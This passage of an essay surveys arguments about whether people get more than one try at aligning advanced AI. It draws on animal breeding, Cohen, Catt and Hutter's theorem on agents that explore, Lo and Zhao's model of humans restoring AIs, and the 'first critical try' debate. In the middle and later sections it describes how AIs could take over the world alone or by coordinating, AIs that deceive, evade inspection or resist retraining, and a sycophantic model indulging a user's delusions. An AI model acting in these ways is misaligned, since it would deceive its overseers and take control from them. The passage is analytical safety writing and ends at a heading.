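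Burton adds the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's idea that people who solve many small problems also learn how to learn, and can apply the resulting habits to unfamiliar problems. Burton doubts that this is enough for existential risks, since people form the habits by making ordinary mistakes, but it gives them a starting point.

Together with Morone and Woodhouse's advice to change the problem, this is the best reply to Bostrom. People can study small asteroid impacts, limited epidemics or the failures of weak AI systems without experiencing the end of the world. Bostrom's own call for foresight depends on such study. As Wildavsky noted, people can anticipate a risk only from experience or theory, so if they rule out experience, they have only theory.

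The reply depends on how well lessons from the harmless cases carry over to the dangerous one. They carry over well for asteroids, because a large rock obeys the same laws of motion as a small one. They carry over less well when the large case behaves in a new way, such as when an accident in a large reactor could burst a building that would have contained an accident in a small one. Nobody knows how different a superintelligence would be from weaker AI systems. The reply therefore shows that people can prepare for an existential risk partly by trial and error, but they still can't rehearse the last step.

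### What a clean record proves

Many small trials without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If every trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and no trial's result affects another's, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record would be surprising if *p* were high enough to push this chance below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is called the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

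After 100 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If a country ran 100 reactors for 20 years without a serious accident, it would have 2,000 clean reactor-years, and the true accident rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or about one in every 670 reactor-years. At that rate, the same 100 reactors would have a serious accident about every seven years.

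The calculation works only if somebody survives a failure and can count it. If a failure is final, each trial adds to the danger. With a 1 percent chance of ruin on each trial, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

| Tries without failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of surviving that many tries, at 1 percent ruin per try |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 90 percent |
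| 100 | 3 percent | 37 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | less than one in a trillion |

Proving by trials that the chance of ruin is below 1 percent would take 300 clean tries (see the table). If the chance were in fact 1 percent, people would have a 95 percent chance of ruin before they finished. Gamblers have long known that repeated small risks of losing everything add up, and Yudkowsky later applied the term "gambler's ruin" to AI. Anyone who survives will see a clean record, whether the risk was tiny or they were lucky.

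Wildavsky's case for trial and error depends on the risk falling as people learn. Suppose the chance of ruin starts at 1 percent per try and halves after every ten tries. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 82 percent. But people have to learn how to halve the risk. They may learn enough from smaller errors that they notice and survive. If the only possible error is the one that ruins them, they learn very little from each success and have to reduce the risk by theory alone.

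Real trials are rarely independent. Running a thousand copies of a program with the same hidden fault is closer to one trial than to a thousand, so a clean record from all of them is weaker evidence of safety than 3/*n* suggests. Dependence can also make repeated tries safer. Suppose that in 1945 there had been a 1 percent chance that, under the laws of physics, any atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Surviving the first test would have shown that later tests of the same kind were safe too. The chance of surviving 100 tests would then have been 99 percent, compared with 37 percent if each test had carried a separate 1 percent risk.

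The trials may also differ from the case that matters. A bull calf reared alone that lets people scratch its head every day for two years gives its owner about 730 trials without an attack. By the rule, the chance of an attack is below about 0.4 percent a day, but that figure no longer applies once the calf is a grown bull. More days with the calf would make the figure look more precise but would not make it apply to the bull.

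### Machines that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a result about ruin for reinforcement learning agents, which are computer programs that choose actions, observe the results and try to collect as much reward as they can. Such an agent has to explore, because it can only learn which actions bring the most reward by trying them. Much of the theory leaves out danger, because it assumes that the agent can always get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

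Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption. They considered agents that are guaranteed, in any world whose behaviour a computer could calculate, to eventually act as well as anyone could from the position they have reached. They showed that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer cause its own destruction. Nearly the same result holds for agents with a weaker guarantee, that they do as well as possible on average over time.

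The proof relies on possibilities the agent cannot rule out. Suppose it has pressed a button ten times, with bad results each time. Everything it has seen still fits a possible world in which the eleventh press brings the highest reward for ever. An agent that never pressed again would do badly in that world, so the guarantee requires it to press again. The same reasoning applies after the eleventh press, and to every other course of action. If one of these courses destroys the agent with at least some fixed probability *ε* each time, the chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Because the agent never stops trying, the ruin calculation applies with no limit on the number of tries, and the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

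The result depends on several assumptions:

- The real world must offer no course of action that brings nearly the highest reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent that found one could stop exploring. They note that the agents already known to have the guarantee explore dangerously even without this assumption.
- The agent must be unable to exclude any calculable world in advance. A person who has never jumped off a cliff is happy to exclude the world in which jumping teaches people to fly.
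- Destruction must stay within reach. If it doesn't, the theorem counts the agent as incapacitated, and that word covers an agent locked in a box as well as one that has made itself permanently safe. Cohen and colleagues reply that in the real world, losing every means of destroying oneself would mean losing a great many other abilities. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program.
- The agent must go on for ever. The theorem gives no date, so the destruction might be a billion years away.

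The theorem applies to agents that insist on eventually finding the best course of action everywhere, and an agent can give up that ambition. It therefore doesn't prove that every curious machine soon destroys itself, or that a society which experiments is doomed. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two options. One always gives half the maximum reward. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and the maximum afterwards, though there is an even chance that it never gives any reward. Trying the uncertain option at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 100, and a sensible agent never tries it again. The agent might miss a great benefit, the kind of loss Wildavsky worried about, but that loss may be worth accepting where the untried option could be fatal.

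Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploring to a mentor. Whenever Mentee expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets the mentor choose what to do. They proved that over time it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. In a small simulated world with a trap in it, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the agents that explored for themselves.

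This works only if the mentor can be trusted to stay out of danger. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. A young herder usually had such a mentor, an older herder who knew which bulls to avoid. Nobody has handled a superintelligence, so the first people to do so would have no such mentor.

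## Arguments from animal breeding to AI since 2018

Another AI, slightly weaker than the one in training, could serve as the missing mentor. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested something like this in 2018 and defended it by comparing AI training with animal breeding.

### Breeding for docility

Christiano was answering Yudkowsky, who had criticised his plans in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). They disagreed partly about evolution. Developers train AI models mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a model so that it does better on its training examples. Yudkowsky compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who spread their genes but gave them hundreds of other aims and no explicit aim of spreading genes. He expects an AI trained hard for one goal to end up with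 different goals too.

Christiano replied that nobody was supervising evolution, whereas developers can train an AI on cases where the intended goal and a likely substitute call for different actions, or where the AI seems to be unobserved. They can also use a system nearly as smart as the AI to guide its training. He wanted AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, and he thought this was closer to breeding a creature for docility than for caring about some precise and complicated thing. He saw a reasonable chance that people could already breed a race of docile superhumans with the basic methods they have.

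He returned to the comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). If people were bred for friendliness and corrigibility, he wrote, they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully and continuously, he thought it would plausibly fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He called this conclusion tentative and gave little argument for it. One researcher who agreed with almost everything else in the piece was "pretty uncertain" about this part.

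The argument depends on small, supervised steps. Each generation judges the next, only slightly more able one, so nobody has to judge a creature far beyond their understanding. Christiano thinks AI can develop this way because he sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would require a sudden jump from low intelligence to high.

Some invented figures show why step size matters. Suppose developers want an AI ten times as capable as today's, on some scale. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, they need about 25 generations and can inspect every one. If each generation doubles in capability, they need only four. But an inspection can miss a fault, which the next supervisor may then inherit. With a 1 percent chance of a miss at each small step, the chance of getting through all 25 without one is 0.99^25, or about 78 percent. If the larger gaps raise the chance of a miss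 to 10 percent, the chance of getting through all four big steps without one is about 66 percent. Small steps are better in this example unless the chance of a miss at each one rises above about 1.7 percent.

Breeding people would also be slow, even if the breeders wanted to hurry. Ten generations of breeding made nearly a fifth of the Siberian foxes eager for human company. Ten human generations, at 25 years each, would take 250 years, and the breeders could watch each generation grow up before choosing which of its members would be parents of the next. Nothing forces AI developers to wait like this. Christiano expects the world to change beyond recognition within years of AI's first large effects, and sees a real chance that it will take only months. His comparison therefore supports expecting many tries more than it supports expecting enough time between them.

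### Traits that nobody watches

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the comparison with natural selection to argue that developers will not get the goals they train for. In a discussion of the book on LessWrong, an internet forum, a reader asked how Yudkowsky and Soares's institute would answer Christiano's point about breeding. A staff member who is not a technical researcher replied, speaking for himself, and said that neither author had seen his answer.

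His main example was the tiger. Its coat has to hide it from deer and other prey, which are bad at telling orange from green. How the coat looks to anyone else doesn't matter, so selection produced one that is bright orange to humans. He expects AI training to work similarly, changing the traits researchers measure and leaving the others free to vary. An AI could then behave well in every test and still have aims that lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

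Tigers are a product of natural selection, not breeding, but he also mentioned bulldogs and pugs. Breeders selected for flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. The fox breeders in Siberia had the same problem on a smaller scale when their foxes developed underbites, which the breeders weren't scoring.

His second point was that dog breeders start with an animal whose basic traits are familiar. Its offspring vary in fairly predictable ways, so a breeder who takes one step at a time can change it only so much. AI developers have no such starting point. They select systems that behave well without knowing how those systems work inside, and he thinks the systems could differ from one another far more than dogs do.

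If he is right, extra tries do little good unless the tests change as well. Deer could select tigers for another million years without making them look any less orange to us. But a breeder, unlike a deer, can notice a new fault and start selecting against it. Breeders could in principle do this with pugs, whose wheezing is easy to hear and harms no one else. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on whether an unwatched trait first causes a small failure or a large one, and the tiger example doesn't show which to expect.

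Mistakes are also easier to deal with when breeders start with a familiar animal. Someone who breeds dogs badly gets a sickly or bad-tempered dog, a failure people already know how to handle. Developers who get an AI wrong may have to work out what kind of failure it is before they can correct it, which uses up time before the next try.

### Finer control than breeding

The reader who asked the question was not persuaded. He pointed out that developers can specify billions of examples of what a model should produce for a given input, giving them far more detailed control than a breeder has. He added that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, yet language models can.

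He also objected to the idea that training could easily produce any of a vast number of systems that all pass the same tests. Gradient descent seems to favour simple solutions, so the possible outcomes are not equally likely. The book suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might come out differently each time developers tried, but he cited experiments showing that separate training runs tend to end in closely connected solutions. Models trained on different data can also form such similar internal representations that one model can use another's without extra training.

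This part of the dispute is about whether the results of training one model are a good guide to the next. A small model that turns out well is useful evidence about its successor if training is regular, and developers can then learn from a series of trials. If training is chaotic, even an exact repeat might turn out differently, and a hundred successes would be a poor guide to the next attempt. The experiments favour regularity, but they concern existing models, and a regular process can still reliably produce something that nobody wanted.

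The reader still thinks it quite probable that AI will kill everyone. He argued that people can learn a good deal about a model from its training data, but that this will stop working once AIs train other AIs on data they generate too fast for humans to monitor. Another member of the institute's staff answered that most laboratories seem to be planning to do this. If so, developers could have ever finer control over training in principle while people check less and less of it.

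A 2026 LessWrong essay, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, takes the optimistic side further. It mainly argues that developers choose the text and tasks a model learns from, just as breeders choose the conditions in which animals live and reproduce. The essay treats dogs as a fairly reassuring case because they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting cortisol than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation.

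According to the essay, training should do better than breeding in two ways. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts a model directly in response to each example. A language model can also represent complicated ideas, such as what its developers want, that a breeder could hardly put into a dog's genes. But a model that can represent what people want may still not act on it. The essay's example is a model that goes along with a distressed user's delusions because its training also rewarded it for pleasing people. Its developers selected for this trait without meaning to, as the pug breeders did with theirs.

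The essay is less reassuring about a very capable AI with a dog's affections, which might prefer to replace humans with better owners. It says that people breeding dogs up to superintelligence would have plenty of time to improve the dogs' goals along the way, and that the equivalent for AI would be to train ability and alignment together, stopping often to check. Faster adjustment allows more corrections in a month, but it also lets the next, more capable model arrive sooner, so developers still have to decide to pause for these checks. The essay also warns that models, unlike most people, can show wide swings in behaviour after training, and that only experiments on the models themselves can reveal such quirks.

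### A lion cub or a golden retriever

Some animal comparisons involve raising an animal rather than breeding one. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and produces a podcast, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. She said that the animal may be charming and its keepers may do everything right, but it could still "tear off your face when it's an adult". She mentioned chimpanzees that lived in people's homes for years and were popular with the neighbours, then attacked the person who had raised them.

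Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, asked in 2024 why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepted that the comparison with a chimpanzee shows that an AI could turn on its developers, but saw no reason to think it shows how likely this is any better than a comparison with a retriever would. He suspected that people choose whichever animal supports their conclusion.

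A commenter replied that the retriever was the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, each one took a long time, and the results are still imperfect. The commenter thought people would probably domesticate lions eventually, but not quickly. Dogs still kill people, which supports the point about imperfect results. The small number of domesticated species is weaker evidence, because the record of failed attempts has gaps.

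Cotra's cub and Barnett's retriever also represent very different amounts of trial and error. The cub, like the hand-reared bull calf, is a case of taming, and its keeper has one animal and a few years to work with. The retriever descends from about 5,300 generations of dogs, and people got rid of many of the ones that bit. An AI model is like the cub in that it is new and grew up under human care. It is like the retriever in that developers reuse what they learned from earlier models, although they have had only years to do this, compared with millennia for dog-keepers. Anyone who cites the retriever as a reason for confidence should therefore explain what replaces those generations of selection.

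Barnett mainly concluded that people should mostly stop relying on such analogies and argue from the details of AI systems. He thought a vivid comparison leaves people with a detailed but false picture, even when it is meant only as an illustration. He expected that people would shape AIs to fill roughly human roles, inspect them and select among them, and that progress would probably be gradual. The process he expected also includes many supervised tries, which is much of what Christiano took from animal breeding.

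Another commenter objected that Barnett had offered no detailed model of future AI either. Barnett called his expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which the commenter considered a more roundabout form of reasoning by analogy. Barnett is right that we can't learn from animals how many chances people will get with AI. An analogy can still help people find which facts to check, such as how much stronger each model is than the last and how long developers wait between models, but it adds very little once they have those facts.

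### People who restore the AIs that helped them

Economists have also studied what selection by people would do to AI. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat humans kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026) tested this idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They use "aligned" in a narrower sense than most alignment researchers do. In their model, an aligned AI spends part of its resources on a service to people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on making more copies of itself.

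In the model, AIs belong to lineages, such as a family of models that share a design and infrastructure. Each AI generation has a fixed chance of a shock that hits every AI at once, such as a shared failure or a cut in the energy supply. After a shock, AIs multiply again only if people restore them or they can restore themselves. People restore aligned AIs more often than self-directed ones, but they sometimes mistake one for the other. Similarly, a herder rebuilding after a drought might replace her lost cows from the family line that gave good milk and did not kick.

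Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times and protects it after a shock, so a lineage that divides its efforts can grow fastest in the long run. When people provide restoration and no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

and the share is zero if the result is negative, or one if it is above one. Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation, *c* is the fraction of its resources that an aligned AI gives up, and *s* is the chance that people restore an aligned AI (they restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − *s*). The last quantity, *h*, is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of what people can do for them. The formula applies when *s* is above one half.

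With a 2 percent chance of a shock and a cost of 10 percent, selection favours 20 percent aligned behaviour if people never misjudge an AI and the AIs can't restore themselves. If people are right 90 percent of the time, the share falls to about 8 percent, and below about 86 percent accuracy it is zero. Even with perfect judgement, the share falls to zero once AIs can do about a fifth as much restoring as people can.

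The time scale is a problem for anyone hoping this process will make AI safe. Lo and Zhao take an AI generation to be three months to a year. A 2 percent chance of a shock per generation means one every 12 to 50 years on average, so people would rarely get to reward the lineages that had helped them. In one simulation, selection ran for 100,000 AI generations, or 25,000 years at three months each, which is longer than people are known with certainty to have kept dogs. Selection may work faster than that, but the model's main results describe its long-run outcome, and people may not have that long to wait.

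People adapt more slowly than AIs in the model, which assumes that 25 to 120 AI generations pass in each human generation and that people inherit the habit of judging AIs carefully. The habit can die out because careful people make the effort while everyone may share the benefit. The model is probably too pessimistic about how people learn, since they can copy a neighbour's good habit within a week, but it may be realistic about the incentive to leave the work to others.

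Selection can also remove the AIs' dependence on people. If investing in their own recovery becomes productive enough, lineages that do so outgrow those that earn restoration by helping people. A growing AI population can have the same effect without any new technology, because people have to spread a limited capacity for restoration over more AIs. Strict control does not solve the problem, because when inspectors make mistakes, heavy penalties can favour AIs that merely appear aligned or evade inspection, and real alignment may fade once the restrictions end. Lo and Zhao therefore want people to develop good ways of judging and rewarding AIs while they can still influence which ones spread.

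In their model, people can die out, but only through a decline over many generations. Its shocks affect the AIs and leave people able to choose which ones to restore. Herders could usually do the same with their animals after a drought or a cattle plague, but the model cannot represent a single AI failure that removes the people who would do the restoring.

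## The claim that AI allows only one critical try, and the replies, 2022 to 2026

Herders who lost cattle to drought or plague lived to rebuild their herds, but Yudkowsky's best-known argument about AI concerns a failure that nobody survives. He set it out in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking.) In the third item, he says that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Writers on AI have argued about the phrase ever since, partly because they disagree about what it means.

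### The argument in steps

Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage at length in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Together with nearby items on Yudkowsky's list, it comes to this:

1. At some point developers will run an AI that is able to kill everyone.
2. If that AI is not aligned, it will kill everyone, and nobody will be left to try again.
3. Whatever developers know about alignment by then, they will have learned from AIs too weak to do this.
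4. The stronger AI will differ from the weaker ones so much that methods which worked on them will probably fail on it.
5. Developers therefore need a method that works the first time on a kind of system they could never safely test, and they are not on course to have one.

The first three steps make the try critical, but they don't make failure likely. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. Taking a sip is a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison couldn't learn from the mistake, but the water is almost certainly fine. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which makes a critical try frightening.

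Critics sometimes understate how much Yudkowsky concedes about learning. He wrote in 2022 that "we can gather all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. He also thinks the problem is solvable, and expects that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He said he would settle for a powerful AI that had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people while doing something useful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one.

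### What people can learn beforehand

Christiano answered the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which also contains his argument about breeding friendly people. He complained that Yudkowsky often slides from the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try to the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal that way, as engineers do in other fields.

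Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, made a similar point in a comment on Christiano's piece. He thought the phrase "first critical try" plays down trial and error on noncritical tries. He added that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the problem and work on it.

Yudkowsky considers this a misreading and argued so at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). One reader of the essay defended him with an example about rent. If Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings this month to pay the rent, Bob doesn't answer her by explaining that selling paintings brings in money. Likewise, Yudkowsky asks whether people will learn enough before the critical try, and saying that they will learn something doesn't answer him. Another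 reader went back to the 2022 list and judged Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration and Marks's comment accurate, because the list is extremely negative about how useful the lessons from weaker AIs will be. Both readers have a point, since the phrase itself leaves room for learning but several other items on the list leave very little.

In the same discussion, Marks restated his view that each level of AI ability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. But he expects work done with weaker AIs to reduce that chance substantially at the next level, through efforts such as researching alignment and control, strengthening the world's defences, and getting the weaker AIs to do useful research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger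 ones. The danger recurs for a limited number of rounds, until a catastrophe happens or people can hand the problem to AIs that will deal with it properly.

Two people can agree on all of this and still be far apart, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there are five rounds, each with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. If preparation cuts the risk to 5 percent a round, that chance rises to 77 percent. If it only cuts the risk to 9 percent, the chance rises to 62 percent, a gain too small to count as much of a strategy. Marks and Yudkowsky both accept that preparation helps, but they disagree about whether the benefit is closer to the first case or the second. Marks said that the 2026 essay had not changed his mind, because it explains that people can fail despite preparing but gives no reason to think that preparation will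 be worth little for AI.

### Four ways for AIs to be able to take over

Carlsmith asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to the first moment when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could take over the world if they tried. From then on, people are safe only if the AIs choose not to take over. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | How people might prevent it |
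|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from others | Spread power widely and keep defences strong |
| Coordination | A group of AIs that are able to act together | Rely less on AIs for defence, and stop them from making plans with one another |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs that each seek power within a short period, without a joint plan | Very hard to prevent, since it needs no communication |
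| Long-term correlation | Several AIs that each seek power over a longer period, without a joint plan | Notice and deal with each case before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks people have a fair chance of preventing the first kind, in which one AI could take over by itself, and should try. The AI would have to be far stronger than everything opposing it. This could happen if one system improved or copied itself very quickly, but governments and companies could also develop AI in a way that keeps any one system from getting that far ahead. No one today could take over the world without the cooperation of others, and Carlsmith suggests asking how much of people's comfort about this comes from trusting each other's aims and how much from other checks.

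The second kind is harder to avoid because preventing the first may require relying on other AIs. People may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise one whose work they can't follow. The more they use AIs to restrain each other, the more power AIs have as a group, and if all of them then cooperated, people might have no way to oppose them. Ordinary software, AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and methods that favour the defender could each reduce this reliance. Developers could also deny AIs any private channel for agreeing on a plan. Carlsmith still expects that, if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will eventually be able to overpower people by cooperating.

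Closing the channels does nothing about the third kind. Several AIs might try to seize power in the same week because a war had made it easier for all of them, or because one had started and the others wanted a share. Timing matters because people may be able to deal with one AI's escape from a laboratory before another escapes six months later, but they might not manage two escapes a few days apart. The last kind is therefore easier to prevent than the third, but failing to prevent it would be more worrying because the AIs would not have to act at nearly the same time.

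Domestic animals never posed any of these problems. Even if every bull in a country charged at once and killed many farmers, people would still be in control.

Carlsmith adds two complications to his own scheme. People might not know that a critical try is under way, and there might be no single first try, only a series of AIs, each a little more likely than the last to succeed if it attempted a takeover. A commenter on his essay thought the whole approach starts too late, because people are more likely to lose meaningful control gradually, as they adopt more capable AI, and the AIs would gain a decisive advantage only afterwards. If so, the critical try might be a decision that looked like an ordinary purchase at the time.

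Another commenter doubted that anyone can reason about future AIs this way. Someone in the 1950s who heard that everyone would one day use an AI in their phone to find the grocery store might have feared a takeover, the commenter argued, yet nobody worries that Siri will conspire to give everyone wrong directions. The comparison is weak because, as a reply pointed out, Siri isn't capable of conspiring. But it does give a fair reason not to assume that the AIs people eventually rely on will be the ones they now imagine.

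### Hard things that worked the first time

People sometimes get complicated things right on the first try, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as his example. They do it by working in safer settings that resemble the dangerous one until they know enough to be confident. Before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown the same type of lander down to about 15 kilometres above the surface and come back, so very little about Apollo 11's descent was new except the last 15 kilometres.

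A forum essay called *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* adds the examples of bridges, which engineers know will stand without building them a hundred times, and the first atomic bomb, which physicists knew would not ignite the air. Its optimism rests partly on the hope that limits on a simple AI will also hold for a stronger one. It gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go and became far better than its makers had expected, but never started playing chess. A commenter replied that this would not reassure anyone about an AI that is meant to be general. The commenter also objected that AI developers have nothing like a bridge's blueprint, because they grow AIs by training them instead of building them to a design.

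The bomb is a mixed example, since the designers of the 1954 hydrogen bomb used the same kind of calculation and got the yield wrong by more than a factor of two. The moon landing is a better example, but it mainly supports Carlsmith's conditional claim that people can succeed the first time if they can find a safe setting that resembles the dangerous one closely enough. He separates the question of whether such a setting exists from the idea of a critical try, and says the worry about AI is largely that none exists.

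### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability, posted on 4 May 2026, uses each of three historical failures to counter a different reason for thinking that a dangerous project has more than one chance.

The first reason is that people can repair the system after it is running. NASA built the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in 1976, to accept new software by radio because engineers couldn't go there to fix it. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. The engineers tried to guess where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact. Yudkowsky compares the update system to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold it up without removing its weight. If the update system breaks,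 engineers still can't reach the machine to repair it.

The lander had by then worked for more than six years, against a planned mission of about 90 days, although no one could go and repair it. Someone could also have caught the mistake by checking the update against the rest of the program before sending it. Neither fact weakens Yudkowsky's point that people who can correct a machine only through the machine itself can lose that ability by using it. The equivalent for AI would be a round of retraining that made a model resist further retraining.

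Yudkowsky uses the Mars Observer spacecraft to argue against relying on tests and theory. NASA launched it in September 1992, eight years after approving it, at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact 330 days into the flight, three days before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, laboratories that imitated conditions in space, an essentially exact knowledge of the physics and years of planning. But no vacuum chamber reproduces eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky stresses that this knowledge helped, since it got the mission to within three days of its goal. It still wasn't enough, and people understand far less about what happens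 inside an AI than NASA understood about valves.

The agency could try again, and in 1996 it launched another orbiter with spare or rebuilt versions of several of the lost instruments. That orbiter returned data until 2006. Yudkowsky himself says the loss was final only for those who had staked part of their careers on the mission. The loss is good evidence that tests can miss things, but it doesn't show how often they do.

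One of his readers, a former aerospace engineer, gave rough figures on that. Until around 2009, about half of the early "cubesats", small, cheap satellites often built by university teams, never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 percent. The reader thinks most of the improvement came from companies that launched many copies of the same satellite and from teams that bought parts that had already flown. If that is right, lessons from earlier flights carried over best when people reused the same hardware. AI developers both reuse and change a good deal between generations.

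The Maginot Line is a counterexample to the view that many small, survivable tries will add up to safety. From 1929 France built expensive fortifications along much of its border to prevent another war like the one it had fought in 1914. It left the forested Ardennes lightly defended because its commanders thought an army would need at least three days to get through, and probably a week. The Germans came through in May 1940 faster than the French could respond, and France fell. French soldiers had fought German ones many times by then, and no single skirmish was fatal to France, but the campaign as a whole was. Yudkowsky compares this to a new shoe company, which can make many bad shoes on the way to a good one but usually has only enough money to fail once as a business. The invasion was also gradual, with one battalion following another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between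 them. France's experience may even have hurt it, since its generals had drawn confident but mistaken conclusions from the previous war.

Readers corrected the history, but their corrections did little to weaken the argument. One pointed out that German technology also mattered, citing the capture of Eben-Emael by glider troops with a new kind of explosive charge. The reader thought this fort was part of the Maginot Line, but it was Belgian. The Line did roughly what its builders wanted, which was to push a German attack north into Belgium, where the best French troops went to meet it. The mistake was in the plan for the gap between the Line and those troops.

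A more serious objection is that every war has a winner. Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked, so having only one try can't be what makes defeat likely. The reader who raised this agrees with Yudkowsky about AI, but attributes the difficulty to the difference between safe tests and the real event, and to how hard the task itself is. A general only has to blunder less than his opponent to win a war, but a space probe has no opponent, and most ways of building one fail.

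Another reader added that a single round between two intelligent players helps the weaker one. A player who wins 60 percent of single games wins about 68 percent of best-of-five matches. An AI that plans to take over also has a critical try, since people may switch it off if they catch it. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, developers catch a misaligned AI. The AI's risk of being caught gives people an advantage in the first such contest, but they may face several and have to win them all. If they had a 90 percent chance of catching each attempt, they would have only about a 35 percent chance of catching all of ten attempts.

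France also recovered, in 1944, because countries that Germany had not conquered came to its aid. In all three cases, people outside the failure could try again. Yudkowsky chose these cases to show how projects fail when their makers get one chance, and they do that well. He could not have chosen a case in which all of humanity failed, because there isn't one.

### When is a try a first try?

One reader asked Yudkowsky's supporters to name any extinction threat that people would get more than one chance to deal with. Extinction is always irreversible, so if "one-shot" means only that, the word adds nothing. The reader's test cases were a large asteroid, extreme global warming and a generation of engineered, highly intelligent psychopaths.

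The replies were more useful than the essay on this point. One proposed that a try is critical when the act of trying tends to prevent further attempts. By that definition, an approaching asteroid sets a deadline but can still allow two tries, if people have time to send a mission, see it fail and send another. A shield close to the Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence would be one too, because it could stop people from launching a better one. Another reader noted that several countries could send missions to the same asteroid and only one would need to succeed, whereas if several companies race to build a superintelligence, the fastest one may settle the outcome for everybody.

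In a long reply to the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed the word "first" separately. He argued that whether a try is a first try is a matter of degree, depending on how much it differs from earlier ones. The first rocket to reach orbit faced conditions that no earlier rocket had met. A capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to a space station and back is hardly a first try, although the astronauts' lives still depend on it. He expects the dangerous moment with AI to be well towards the first-try end of the scale.

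He also expects several such moments, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and an aligned generation can still produce a misaligned successor. If there were only one critical try, and developers were no more over-optimistic than people usually are about their projects, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. If two independent tries at those odds both had to succeed, the chance would be 4/9, or 44 percent. Poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy and competition between companies lower his estimate further, to 10 or 20 percent if the companies keep to their present plans. These figures are rough judgements, and his overall forecast is less gloomy because governments might agree on rules that change those plans.

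His scheme suggests two remedies. Developers can make the first try less novel by running large tests that closely resemble the real situation. They can also make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and rewarding AIs for cooperating, so that a misaligned one does less harm. Morone and Woodhouse advised much the same for chemicals and reactors, that people should change a problem until it suits trial and error.

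### Good behaviour during a test

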